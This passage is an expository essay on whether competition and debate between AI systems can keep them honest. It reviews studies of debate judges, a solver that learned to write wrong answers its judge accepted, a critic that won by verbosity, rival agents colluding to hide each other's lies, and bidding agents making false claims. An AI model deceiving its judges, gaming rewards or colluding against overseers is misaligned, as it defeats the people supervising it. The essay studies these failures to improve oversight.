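The last assumption replaces verification, because a user who knows exactly how an adviser distorts the facts can correct for it. Lying then gains the adviser nothing unless it also hides information. Collina and colleagues liken this kind of commitment to the deployment of a model with fixed parameters, whose behavior users learn from experience. A merchant that rewrites its agent's instructions every night has not committed in this way.

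They also prove a version in which the user tests every adviser and then consults only the best one. This is closer to how customers choose products, and it drops the assumption that an aligned adviser could tell her the best choice. The advisers' biases must still cancel out.

Their first experiments tested whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does. In one, a language model played the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model then played the advisers, using up to 100 rewordings of the user's prompt. They did something similar with movie ratings, and compared models' and real people's answers to opinion polls. In each case, the best weighted mixture was substantially closer to the user than the best single adviser.

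A mixture has an advantage here, because it can always put all its weight on the best adviser. Rewording a prompt also tends to produce scattered errors, which cancel out more easily than a bias that every company shares. The poll data are therefore better evidence. In a separate simulation of the version with one chosen adviser, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and sometimes much better. The simulation tests the mathematics in simple cases, but doesn't show that real AI companies behave like the advisers in the model.

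### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a more direct way to have AI systems expose each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model judges. They hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the early experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Debate is often compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025)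 describes a 2024 result in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate. The researchers selected the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. They did not assign beliefs to the model judges in the table.

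| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate raised their accuracy to 57.6%, but guessing would have been right half the time, so this is still a weak basis for supervising anything important. Combining several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%.

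Debate helps some judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic agree or disagree with it. The judge could see the whole problem. They compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

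The critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no significant difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections and treat them as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the two-seller example, in which an accusation is useful only if the buyer can check it. Another round of rebuttals produced no measurable improvement.

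Models trained by debate can learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge whose verdicts set its reward. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic that was rewarded more when the solver was rewarded less, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

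That result required limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, competition taught the critic to write at length, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to deceive the judge unless developers restrict the players.

Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges (62%) sided with the debater whose argument exploited a cognitive bias. Noticing the bias did not seem to help, since 8 of the 13 judges who mentioned a bias still sided with that debater. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies did better, but there were only eight of them.

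Debate seems most useful when debaters can point to evidence the judge lacks or to an error she can confirm. It is least reliable when she has to decide which side sounds right.

### Rivals with the same blind spot

Competing models may have learned from similar data, so they may share biases. In the doctor's example, both companies gain when she prescribes something. Suppose some patients have a third condition, for which either drug is worth 0.5 and no treatment is worth 0.6. If neither adviser tells the doctor about this condition and she prescribes the two drugs equally often, each adviser gets 0.5 plus an average bonus of 0.15, for a total of 0.65. An adviser would get only 0.6 by telling her to prescribe nothing, so both stay silent.

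The biases no longer cancel out, and *ε* rises to 0.075. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 0.15, and these patients lose 0.1. More advisers from drug companies would not help, but one from an insurer that gains 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes nothing would make the biases cancel out again and would have a reason to speak up. The number of advisers therefore matters less than whether, for each truth that some advisers would rather hide, another gains from revealing it.

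Developers can create such opposition even between copies of one model. Kenton and colleagues gave opposite rewards to a solver and a critic that shared all their parameters, and the critic still exposed errors. But opposite rewards cannot help with errors that neither copy can recognize.

Shared mistakes are also a problem for groups of judges. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Mixing different models can help. When Carro and colleagues had seven model judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of different models but fell from 51% to 48% in panels of identical ones.

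### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Two merchants that both make false claims may prefer not to expose each other. Suppose A could gain 10 by exposing B's claim, but B would retaliate by exposing A's, and A would then earn 2 less on every later sale. If each sale has a 95% chance of leading to another, A expects 19 more sales and would lose 38 by exposing B, so it stays silent. If the chance is 80%, A expects four more sales and would lose only 8, so it exposes B. The prospect of future sales, which can keep merchants honest with their customers, can therefore also keep them from exposing each other.

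The theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* does not rule this out. It covers only what one adviser would gain by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs, not an agreement among several advisers or a threat to retaliate later. AI agents might find such arrangements easier than people do, since copies of one model could each predict, without communicating, that the other will stay silent.

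A merchant outside the arrangement can break it, which is a reason to make it easy for new merchants to enter a market. Debate offers a stronger safeguard when one side's reward is whatever the other side loses, because the two then have no joint gain to divide. But this covers only the rewards that the developer controls. Two coding agents that both wanted an insecure program to pass review would still have a reason to cooperate, however the judge rewarded the winner.

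### When exposing a lie costs more than telling it

A merchant can write a false battery claim in a second, but a rival needs a thirty-hour test to disprove it. Suppose testing the battery and publicizing the result cost 50, and exposing the liar frees up sales worth 200. A single honest rival would gain 150. If eight honest rivals would split those sales, each would get only 25, less than the cost of the test, so each would leave it to the others. Adding merchants makes collusion harder to sustain, but it also gives each merchant less reason to investigate.

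Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. When disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders can disclose less because they expect others to disclose more, and adding senders may leave a receiver worse off. When lying or concealment is costly instead, each sender's openness can encourage the others to be more open.

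A marketplace can respond by paying whoever exposes a lie. In the example with eight rivals, the test would be worthwhile if the exposer received the liar's deposit and that deposit was more than 25. The marketplace would have to verify accusations before paying, or merchants would invent them. But it could limit its checks to claims that a rival had challenged.

A truthful warning may fail if nobody believes it, even when the sender gives up nothing to send it. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one AI agent in a group knew which room was deadly. In the 79 runs when that agent was honest, 44% of the agents who expressed skepticism entered the room, compared with 21% of the rest. Claude Opus 5 was skeptical of honest warnings 84% of the time. These agents had reason to be careful, since another player might well lie, but doubting everyone also protects liars from exposure.

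### Why cross-examined bidders went on deceiving

In one version of the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the two agents could question each other over several turns. When the instructions did not mention deception, 80 to 92% of these sessions contained a false claim, compared with 84 to 94% when each agent made a single proposal. Agents made about three distinct false claims per session in both versions. Questioning did not make the bidding honest, though the rate of false claims per turn may have fallen somewhat, since longer sessions give agents more chances to lie.

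The two bidders were competing for a single contract, so their interests were directly opposed. But neither could see the other's real abilities or prove anything to the client, who had only the transcript. If one bidder said its rival's schedule looked unrealistic, the rival could deny it, and the client couldn't tell who was right.

When neither bidder could meet the client's requirements, a bidder that exposed its rival's false promise still had to make one of its own to win. It would have helped the client most to learn that neither could do the job on those terms, but neither bidder gained by telling her. A third bidder who could do the work would have had a reason to tell her, as would a consultant she paid whether or not she hired anyone.

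Cross-examination might have worked better if the bidders could have demanded evidence. A junior developer can promise to build an online shop in 14 days, but if the developer can show the client delivery dates from earlier jobs, a rival need only ask for them. Refusing to provide them would then count against the developer, much as an unpublished battery test counts against a merchant.
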